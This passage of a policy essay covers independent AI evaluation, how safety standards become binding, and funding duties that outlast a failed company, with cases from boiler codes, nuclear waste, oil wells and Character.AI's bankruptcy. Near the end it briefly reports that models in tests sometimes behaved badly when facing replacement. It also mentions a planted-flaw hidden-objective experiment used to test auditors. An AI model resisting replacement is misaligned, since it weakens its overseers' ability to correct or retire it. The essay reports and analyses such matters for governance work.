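Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers. Governments could pay for students' training in return for several years of service, as US intelligence agencies do. Developers could lend engineers to build shared test tools, which help smaller evaluators repeat one another's work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But evaluators who all use the same tests will miss the same problems, and developers can train their models to do well on those tests.

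Good tools are also of limited use to evaluators who don't control the model and the computers that run it. Adan and colleagues studied a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tests on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself. In the African projects they examined, evaluators who designed tests but did not control these resources had partial independence at most.

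Certification could show which evaluators are competent. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but registration alone is little evidence of competence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. An examiner could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw, much as Anthropic did in its hidden-objective experiment, and record who found it. The result would be more direct evidence of skill than a degree or a former job at a developer, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

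### The British and American institutes

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $10 million for the 2026 financial year and a few dozen staff. Private donors can now give an evaluator more than CAISI's annual budget. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, although they may cover several years of work.

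Both institutes get access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements. Any institute with about 100 specialists depends heavily on a few of them. The British institute lost its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, when Jade Leung, who had helped build it, stepped back for personal reasons. She remains its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

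CAISI may soon have much more to do. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make it the main licensing authority for the independent organisations that assess frontier models, and under a bill introduced in July, it would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. With its present budget, it could end up like the FAA office at Boeing, where a few dozen officials relied on what a much larger group told them.

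### Binding funding to access

Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and evaluator access for several years in one agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would include models used only inside the company. A company that wanted to shut evaluators out would also have to break its funding commitment, which would attract more attention than a slow reply to a request for records.

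The agreement would need a penalty to have much force. For example, a developer that promised $10 million a year for five years could owe the remaining $30 million at once if it ended access after two. The evaluators could use that money to keep working on public models and finish their reports. But $30 million is a small price for a large developer with something to hide, and a bankruptcy could end both the money and the access. A levy and a legal right of access would be safer because a company could not cancel either. The joint agreement is more useful as a temporary measure until a legislature acts.

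### The danger from spies

Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overseer with access to unreleased models at every major developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

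Developers have security problems too, so keeping evaluators out would not make the models secure. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI, without taking copies of a model away. This reduces the damage from a break-in at the evaluator's office, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on the company, which may be able to see what they search for and can switch off their accounts. One answer is to give a regulator or arbitrator the power to restore access, and for evaluators to keep their notes on separate equipment.

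Several evaluators could each examine one type of risk, so that no single break-in would expose everything. But they might then miss a danger that becomes clear only in their combined findings. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that a central body publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most dangerous technical details. They would set these rules before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague.

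## How a written standard becomes binding on firms

An evaluator with good access can show that a company falls short of a safety standard, but the company can ignore the finding unless a law, an insurer, a customer or a court makes the standard binding. Most safety standards begin as private documents that nobody has to follow. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began that way, and it has bound manufacturers for more than a century.

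### The boiler code

Nineteenth-century American manufacturers mostly built boilers to their own designs. Federal laws of 1838 and 1852 required inspections of steamboat boilers but did not cover boilers in factories, where insurers did much of the early safety work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them, but an owner who disliked the inspector's advice could go without insurance.

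In March 1905 a boiler explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Another shoe factory exploded in nearby Lynn in 1906. According to ASME, the two disasters led the governor to demand prompt action in his inaugural address. In 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules, with the state's chief inspector and members from boiler manufacturers, users, insurers and operating engineers. The board issued its construction rules in 1908.

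Ohio wrote its own boiler law in 1911. A boiler that was legal in one state could now be illegal in another, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want a single code. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* records that the society formed a committee in September 1911 to write one and published the code in the spring of 1915.

The code gave inspectors something they could calculate. Its central formula set the highest pressure at which a boiler could work:

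P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, *R* the inside radius and *F* a safety factor of 5. A boiler with half-inch plate, steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 36 inches could run at up to (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (36 × 5), or about 122 pounds per square inch. If a manufacturer and an inspector disagreed about the limit, they could check each other's arithmetic.

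ASME could not force anyone to use the formula. The code became binding through a chain of steps:

1. A state or city passes a law that requires new boilers to meet the code.
2. A manufacturer obtains ASME's permission to put its stamp on boilers.
3. An inspector who works for an insurer or a public authority checks each boiler during construction.
4. State or insurance inspectors examine the boiler again in use, and the owner needs a valid certificate to keep running it.

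In 1916 ASME formed a committee made up only of representatives from states and cities that had adopted its boiler code or were about to. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors was founded in 1919 to make enforcement uniform. Canada adopted the code in 1938, and by 2008 ASME had certified more than 5,000 manufacturers in 75 countries. One weakness is that manufacturers generally choose and pay the agency that inspects their work. Since 1997 ASME has required these agencies to hold its accreditation, so it can act against lenient ones.

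### How much of the fall in deaths was due to the code?

*The Locomotive*, the Hartford company's magazine, counted 383 deaths from US boiler explosions in 1905 and 280 in 1910. The National Board counted 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels between 1992 and 2001, or about 13 a year. That is roughly 95% fewer than in 1910, or about 98% fewer per capita.

The two counts are not strictly comparable because Hartford relied heavily on newspaper reports, while the National Board used reports from inspectors and insurers. Popular histories repeat a figure of 1,300 to 1,400 explosions a year around 1910, more than twice Hartford's count of 533. Some caution about such histories is sensible, because Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one historical study of engineering codes that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial.

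Several other changes would have reduced deaths from boiler explosions without any code. Factories replaced their own steam engines with electricity from central power stations, and railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels. Steel improved, welding replaced riveting, and automatic controls cut off the fuel when the water ran low. From 1911, state laws made employers compensate injured workers, which gave employers another reason to maintain their boilers. Britain had already reduced its deaths to a few dozen a year by 1900 without a compulsory construction code. It had insurers' inspections and an 1882 law that required an inquiry into explosions.

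The code probably still deserves some of the credit. It helped spread better engineering, for example by banning the weakest type of riveted seam on larger boilers, and it kept deaths low while working pressures rose. Comparing states that adopted it early with those that adopted it late would provide better evidence than the national trend.

### Four routes to force

A law can make a standard binding by citing it, as the boiler laws do. Legislators usually name a particular edition. This stops an industry committee from weakening the law by publishing a less strict edition, but the law falls behind the technology until somebody updates it. A law that automatically adopts every future edition stays current, but it gives a private committee the power to change the law, and some American courts have refused to allow that.

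Insurers can require firms to comply with a standard before selling them a policy, as fire insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories' standards. An insurer has a reason to be strict about losses it would have to cover, but not about harm to people who cannot claim or losses above the policy limit. It can also exclude an unfamiliar risk from the policy, in which case it has no reason to inspect for that risk.

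Customers can refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on certain contracts to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials. Such a requirement needs no new regulator, but it affects only companies that want the business.

Courts also apply standards when they decide whether a company that caused harm took reasonable care. Breaking a recognised standard is evidence against the company, but following one does not guarantee a win. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But liability comes only after the harm, and a victim can collect only if the company still has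 money.

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage would prefer a federal law with fines for frontier AI developers, but he also wants insurers, investors and government purchasers to demand compliance, partly to avoid capture. To use invented numbers, if each of these four routes independently had a 30% chance of disappearing within 20 years, the chance of losing all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A manufacturer that leaves ASME today still cannot sell boilers in most states, and if one state repealed its boiler law, insurers there could keep asking for the ASME stamp.

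But the routes are rarely independent. If there is also a 10% chance of a single event that ends all four, such as a federal law that overrides state rules and protects companies from lawsuits, the chance of losing all four rises to about 11%. The routes also rely on the same text, so whoever captures the committee that writes the standard influences all of them. That is why one misleading letter about the boiler code could do so much damage to Hydrolevel.

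### Do standards need sanctions?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private, voluntary standards are the best practical way to govern AI because the people who write them know the technology, can revise them quickly and can apply them across borders. They concede that such standards do not bind anyone and that industry can capture them, but object to comparing them with an ideal regulator that does not exist. That objection is fair, and two industries that tried to regulate themselves after disasters allow a more realistic comparison.

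In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main US chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, with codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other matters. Members had to sign up to the codes and report on their own progress, but the association sent no outside inspectors and had no explicit penalties for companies that did little.

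In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tracked more than 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government. They found no evidence that the industry's self-regulation programme sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than other companies. Members also tended to pollute more than similar companies, so some may have joined for the programme's reputation without intending to change much.

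Emissions were only one of the programme's targets. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that members' plants had more toxic pollution but about 69% fewer accidents than similar plants outside the programme. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary codes work best where a company already has good reason to be careful. In the early 2000s the association began to require outside certification.

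American nuclear utilities built a stronger scheme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. About every two years, an institute team that includes engineers from other utilities visits each plant and watches the staff work for a week or two. The institute grades the plant from 1 to 5, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see the institute's reports and can shut a plant down.

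In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, depended on the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where years of criticism from the institute had achieved little. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. The institute then told the board of the company that ran the plant that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

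According to industry figures, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. New federal rules, better training and the cost of lost electricity sales would also have reduced them, so the institute's share is uncertain. The institute and the commission also failed to catch serious problems in time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

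The nuclear scheme had two advantages that an AI version would lack. Most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The utilities also believed that one more accident could close every plant in the country. It is less clear that a disaster at one AI developer would ruin the rest. The institute keeps its grades confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge its work.

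### AI verification laws

Several American states passed laws on outside verification of AI in 2026, and Congress is considering a bill. The European Union relies on standards to fill in the details of its AI Act. The table shows what each requires and what would happen if a developer stopped cooperating.

| Measure | What a developer must do | If the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing; it may hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) | It has no audit to show a court |
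| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing; it may join a pilot that ends in March 2031 | It loses some favourable evidence in private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | The duty continues while it operates in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Undergo audits, with licensed IVOs assessing the very largest developers | The duty would continue |
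| EU AI Act | Meet legal requirements; following a harmonised standard is optional | The duties continue while it sells in the EU |

**California.** SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The bill's main incentive comes from liability, since an audit under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Under an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have persuaded more companies to seek certification, but it would also have made lenient certifiers very valuable, as US rules did for lenient credit rating agencies. The bill still lets an IVO take its fee from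 the company it assesses.

Connecticut can approve up to five IVOs for its pilot, which starts in October 2027, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). A developer sued over an injury or property damage can use a verification as evidence, unless it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It can never use a verification to defend against state enforcement. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only 15 months. Few lawsuits about verified models will have reached judgment by then, so the state will have little evidence of whether the incentive works.

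Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the only one of the three state laws that requires developers to undergo an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs. However, the developer chooses the auditor and sends the state only a redacted report. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

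The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Illinois act, including the safety framework that the act requires it to write. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized, so Illinois has turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company can change the framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model could therefore lower its standard first and pass the audit.

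The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $3 million is 0.006%. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million also no longer needs an audit the following year, so a company in financial trouble could avoid audits just when it had the strongest reason to cut its spending on safety.

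One feature of the Illinois law helps it last. The state can let developers comply through a federal law, but only if that law has equivalent or stricter rules on incident reports and outside audits. If the federal rules later became weaker, the state would have to update its list of accepted federal laws, and the Illinois duties would apply again. This works only if Congress does not override state law.

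Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, large developers would need a yearly audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessments by licensed IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would happen twice a year and the Department of Commerce would be in charge of the licences. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

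The bill's prospects are uncertain. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed by the time the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to start again.

A federal law would reach developers that a state cannot, and no company could avoid it by leaving a voluntary scheme, but it could make the whole system easier to end. The sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws with a single licensing scheme under a cabinet secretary, a president who opposed it could delay the licences or choose lenient IVOs, and the states could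 no longer step in. A federal minimum that let states keep stricter rules would preserve a second way to bind developers, though they would have to meet more than one set of requirements.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad legal requirements, for example that providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software must manage risks. Harmonised standards set out in detail how to meet these requirements. Once the EU's standards bodies have written a standard and the European Commission has published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

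In 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date because hundreds of experts had to agree on methods for a technology that lacked settled ones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, saying that companies could not sensibly prepare without the standards. A law that depends on a private text can therefore stall when the text is late, and companies that sit on the committees may gain from the delay. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when the standards bodies fail to deliver, which limits this danger if the Commission is willing to do so.

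Developers of general-purpose models can meanwhile use a code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, but it still has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission can fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. Of the AI measures discussed here, the EU's would best survive a company's withdrawal.

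### Who pays for a standard that everyone can read?

Once a law cites a private standard, people have to obey a text they may have to buy. In 2013, three American standards bodies, including ASTM International and the National Fire Protection Association, sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for posting such standards online. Public.Resource.Org argued that nobody can own the law. The standards bodies argued that sales pay for writing standards, and that without this income either taxpayers would have to pay or industry would gain more influence.

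In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the non-profit, holding that posting the legally binding text for free, without commercial purpose, was fair use, an exception to copyright. The standards bodies had not shown that they lost sales, although copies had been online for years. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The EU's highest court reached a similar result on different grounds in March 2024, when it ordered the Commission to release several harmonised standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law. Two international standards organisations have since challenged how the Commission applies that ruling.

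The loss of income may be smaller than the standards bodies feared, since engineers still pay for searchable editions, training and explanations of what has changed. But the risk grows as governments adopt more of a body's standards, because anyone may post the adopted ones for free. The proposed Pro Codes Act would let American standards bodies keep their copyright if they let people read the text online without charge. It won a majority in the House in 2024 but narrowly missed the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.

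A new AI standards body could avoid the dispute by not relying on sales of its standards. California's agency must publish its criteria for IVOs on its website, and a body funded by a levy or an endowment could do the same with its standards. Free access matters more for AI than for boilers, because researchers and the public can't point out what a safety test misses unless they can read it.

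## Duties that continue after a company fails

A fine works only if the company still exists and can pay. Roughly half of listed companies disappear within about a decade, so a company required to monitor a risk for 50 years will probably be gone long before it finishes. Somebody has to set aside money for the monitoring while the company is healthy, and somebody else has to be ready to take over the work.

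### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that being judgment-proof makes companies less careful before any accident happens. In Shavell's example, an owner with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because the rest of the loss falls on the victims.

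Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, and that $3 million of safety work would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The work is worth doing because it prevents $10 million of expected harm (1% of $1 billion). But a company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the work saves the company only $1 million in expected losses, and it doesn't do it. The company would need more than $300 million in assets before the spending paid for itself.

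The problem is smaller if a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the safety work costs $1.5 million and a court would accept it as reasonable care. Doing the work then frees the company from a 2% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so it does the work. If it had to pay for every accident regardless of care, the work would reduce its expected loss by only $1 million, and it would still refuse.

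Companies with limited assets are also tempted into activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell describes a utility that has only a hundred million dollars to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Long delays make this worse, because a company that is rich when it creates a risk loses nothing if it pays its profits out to shareholders and dissolves before the harm appears.

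A law can require such companies to buy insurance. Shavell found that this works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make the company less careful, since it no longer risks even its own assets. AI insurers would struggle to judge a company's care without a settled measure of a model's danger. A law can instead require a minimum level of assets, but this may shut out small companies that could afford the expected cost of their accidents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) returns to this drawback. Direct safety rules avoid both problems but depend on how much the regulator knows. Shavell's earlier paper suggests combining the remedies.

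### Forms of financial assurance

Insurance suits accidents that may never happen. Guarding waste or securing old models will certainly cost money, so regulators can ask a company for financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee provided in advance in case the company fails.

| Form | How it works | What happens in insolvency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The company pays cash to a separate trustee | Creditors normally cannot take the money, but there may be too little of it |
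| Surety bond | A bonding company promises a fixed sum if the company defaults | The bonding company pays that sum, even if the work costs more |
| Insurance | An insurer covers listed events | The insurer pays claims under the policy, but cover can lapse when premiums stop |
| Parent guarantee | The company's owner promises to pay | The promise is worth little if the owner fails too |
| Industry pool | The other companies in the industry share the cost | The pool works if only a few companies fail at once |

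Companies usually prefer guarantees to trust funds, because a guarantee doesn't require them to set aside cash. Some American states required even less and accepted large coal companies' own promises to restore their mines. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. The companies later replaced most of these promises with proper bonds, but if they had gone into liquidation instead, the states would have had little to collect.

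American nuclear operators have an industry pool for accidents. Once a damaged plant's own $500 million of insurance runs out, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Total coverage is about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI companies would have far fewer members, and they could fail at the same time.

### How an assumed return can hide a shortfall

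A trust fund needs less money today than it will eventually spend, because its investments earn a return in the meantime. For a duty that costs the same amount each year, the deposit is

deposit = yearly cost × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

where *r* is the return after inflation and *n* the number of years. Monitoring that costs $10 million a year for 50 years needs about $314 million today at a 2% return and $215 million at 4%. (A duty without an end date would need $500 million at 2%, by the formula for endowments.)

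A company that persuades its regulator to accept an assumed return of 4% therefore saves $99 million without cutting any monitoring from the plan. If the fund then earns only 2%, the money runs out after about 28 years, leaving the last 22 unfunded. By then the executives who argued for the higher figure will have retired, and the company will probably no longer exist to make up the difference. A low estimate of the yearly cost has the same effect.

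To reduce the danger, an authority that the company cannot replace should set the assumed return, and the company should add money every few years if costs rise or returns are lower than assumed. These extra payments help only while the company can still make them.

### Nuclear waste funds in Sweden and the United States

Sweden applies both rules. A reactor owner must pay for dismantling its plant and burying the waste, even if its operating licence ends. The owners pay fees into a state-run fund and give two guarantees. One covers the gap between the fund and the cost of dealing with existing waste, and the other covers the risk that costs turn out higher. Every three years SKB, which the reactor owners jointly own, estimates the remaining cost. The Swedish National Debt Office, Riksgälden, reviews the estimate and proposes fees and guarantees to the government.

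The fund held SEK 82.9 billion at the end of 2024, after a real return of 4.69% that year, according to Kärnavfallsfonden's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). That is a little over half of the SEK 151 billion that SKB estimates as the remaining cost from 2027 onwards. Future fees and returns are supposed to supply the rest. If the owners fail, the guarantees should cover the shortfall. Riksgälden has proposed guarantees totalling about SEK 88 billion for 2027–2029.

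Riksgälden's *Kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp* (2026) describes past costs as systematically underestimated and attributes the latest, much larger increase in the estimates to SKB's efforts to correct the causes. Yet the proposed fees are about the same as the current ones, partly because the government now allows a higher discount rate, which works like the higher assumed return in the example above.

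In December 2025 the government also began to assume that reactors will run for 60 years instead of 50, which lowered the fees for 2026 and raised the second guarantee. Forsmark, the largest plant, paid 5.6 öre per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and 3.1 öre in 2026 (100 öre make one krona). The new assumption may well be right, since the owners have invested in running their reactors that long, but it means Sweden holds less cash and relies more on the owners' promises.

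Those promises come from the reactor owners' parent companies, according to Riksgälden's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*. The German energy company Uniper, the main owner of the Oskarshamn plant, nearly collapsed in 2022 after Russia cut its gas deliveries, and survived because the German state took it over. If Germany had refused, Uniper's guarantee might have been worth very little, though cash in the fund would have been safe.

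The Swedish repository has to isolate spent fuel for at least 100,000 years, longer than any fund could pay people to supervise it. The design therefore relies on copper canisters, clay and about 470 metres of rock to isolate the waste without staff. This replaces an almost endless duty with decades of construction. Finland is further along, having licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

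The United States has collected plenty of money for disposing of spent nuclear fuel but has not built a repository for it. A 1982 law set a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour on nuclear electricity and required the federal government to start collecting spent fuel by 31 January 1998. Congress approved the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, for policy reasons according to a House committee account in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). In 2013 a court ruled that the government could not keep charging the fee when it no longer had a disposal programme. The fee, which had raised about $750 million a year, stopped in May 2014.

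The US Nuclear Waste Fund held $51.4 billion on 30 September 2025. In the year to that date it earned $1.9 billion and spent $11.7 million, or 0.6% of its earnings, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Congress must approve any spending (Zaremba, 2026, *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste*), and it has not funded work on the repository for more than 15 years.

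Utilities sued over the missed 1998 deadline, and taxpayers have paid them $12.2 billion so far from a separate government account. The remaining bill was an estimated $38.6 billion in September 2025, according to figures published by the Energy Communities Alliance. A year earlier, it was $44.5 billion (American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*). Spent fuel remains at 75 sites, about a quarter of which no longer have a working reactor. Maine Yankee's owners closed their reactor in 1997 and had demolished the plant by 2005, but the company still exists to guard the fuel, which costs about $10 million a year.

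The American fund would survive if all the utilities went bankrupt, but it depends on Congress. In Sweden, Riksgälden can approve payments from the Swedish fund under existing rules, and it released SEK 4.1 billion in 2024. A fund for long-horizon risks needs a rule like this so that work can continue without a new political decision every year.

### Oil wells and bonds that were too small

An unplugged oil well can leak methane and pollute groundwater for decades after it stops producing. Companies that drill on US federal land have to post bonds for plugging their wells. In 2019, when the minimum bond amounts still dated from the 1950s and 1960, the Government Accountability Office reported that the average bond was $2,122 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the land cost about $20,000 to $145,000. The average bond covered at most about a tenth of the cost. Large companies also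 often sell ageing wells to smaller ones, which passes the duty to plug them to owners less able to pay for it.

In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion to clean up wells whose owners had disappeared. In 2024 the Interior Department raised the minimum bond for a lease from $10,000 to $150,000, an increase officials had put off for more than 60 years. A bond that rose automatically with costs would not have needed their decision.

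Canada's Supreme Court applied a different remedy in its 2019 *Redwater* decision. When an Alberta oil company went bankrupt, the trustee wanted to sell the productive wells, pay the company's lender and abandon the others. The court ruled five to two that the estate had to meet its clean-up duties before it paid creditors. This gives lenders a reason to check a company's old wells before they lend, but it cannot pay for all the work if the estate is worth less than the cost of the clean-up.

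### What outlasts an AI developer

An AI developer leaves no radioactive waste or open wells, but several of its duties would still matter after it had closed.

| Duty | Why it continues | What somebody must do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model | Keep the weights secure, transfer them safely or destroy every copy |
| Incident records | Investigators may need them to recognise a similar failure | Move them to a public body that can keep and search them |
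| User data | Private conversations stay sensitive for years | Delete them or hold a buyer to the original promises |
| Monitoring of released models | Copies and products built on them stay in use | Keep testing them and warn users about new dangers |

Weights are the hardest to deal with because the company's creditors want the highest price for them, while the public may be better off if somebody destroys a dangerous model or keeps it under guard so that researchers can check whether it caused a later incident. Custody achieves much less if the developer has already published the weights. The remaining work is then mostly monitoring, which nobody owns as an asset or has a commercial reason to pay for.

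### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The first prominent test concerns Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that investors once valued at more than $1 billion. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it sell its assets with a court's approval. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the assets offered for sale or licence included AI models, training data and users' private conversations.

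One of the company's chatbots described itself to users as a "safe, confidential space". The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert to advise the court on the sale (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

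A week later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract offered the assets "as is" and contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for user data. By 23 November, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all, according to *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (Cedar News, 2026).

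The first known bidder offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its consumer data, including chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected. The winning bid at an auction in early December was more than $32 million, which the court still has to approve. The company said user data will move to the buyer with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

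The states and the Justice Department therefore won some protection, but they had to fight for it during a sale that took about seven weeks from filing to auction. Jones wanted the court to wait until it knew how the company had built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. Courts hesitate to wait because a chatbot service loses value as its users leave, which reduces what creditors receive. Those creditors can include people with injury claims, and Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

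Congress created the ombudsman's role in 2005, after a bankrupt online toy shop had tried to sell its customers' details despite promising never to share them. The ombudsman in the Character.AI case can also review a sale of AI-related assets, but advises only on privacy. US bankruptcy law provides no comparable expert to advise a judge on whether a buyer can protect a dangerous model from theft. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but this power doesn't cover domestic buyers who might be careless. Character.AI's models were made for entertainment, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

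A bankruptcy trustee may also want to abandon a model that costs more to guard than it would sell for. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon property in violation of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The property in that case was sites contaminated with toxic oil. A similar limit could apply to model weights, but only if a legislature first passed a law on how to store them.

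### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons were that researchers can still learn from old models, some users value them, models in tests had sometimes behaved badly when they faced replacement, and models might have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and stores the record with the weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote at the time that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

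Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models goes slightly further. It makes an exception for cases such as a legal duty to delete weights, and adds that Anthropic "will also try to find a way to preserve these weights" if the company ceases to exist. Neither document names a successor or sets money aside for this, and a buyer who acquired the weights in a liquidation would not have made Anthropic's promise.

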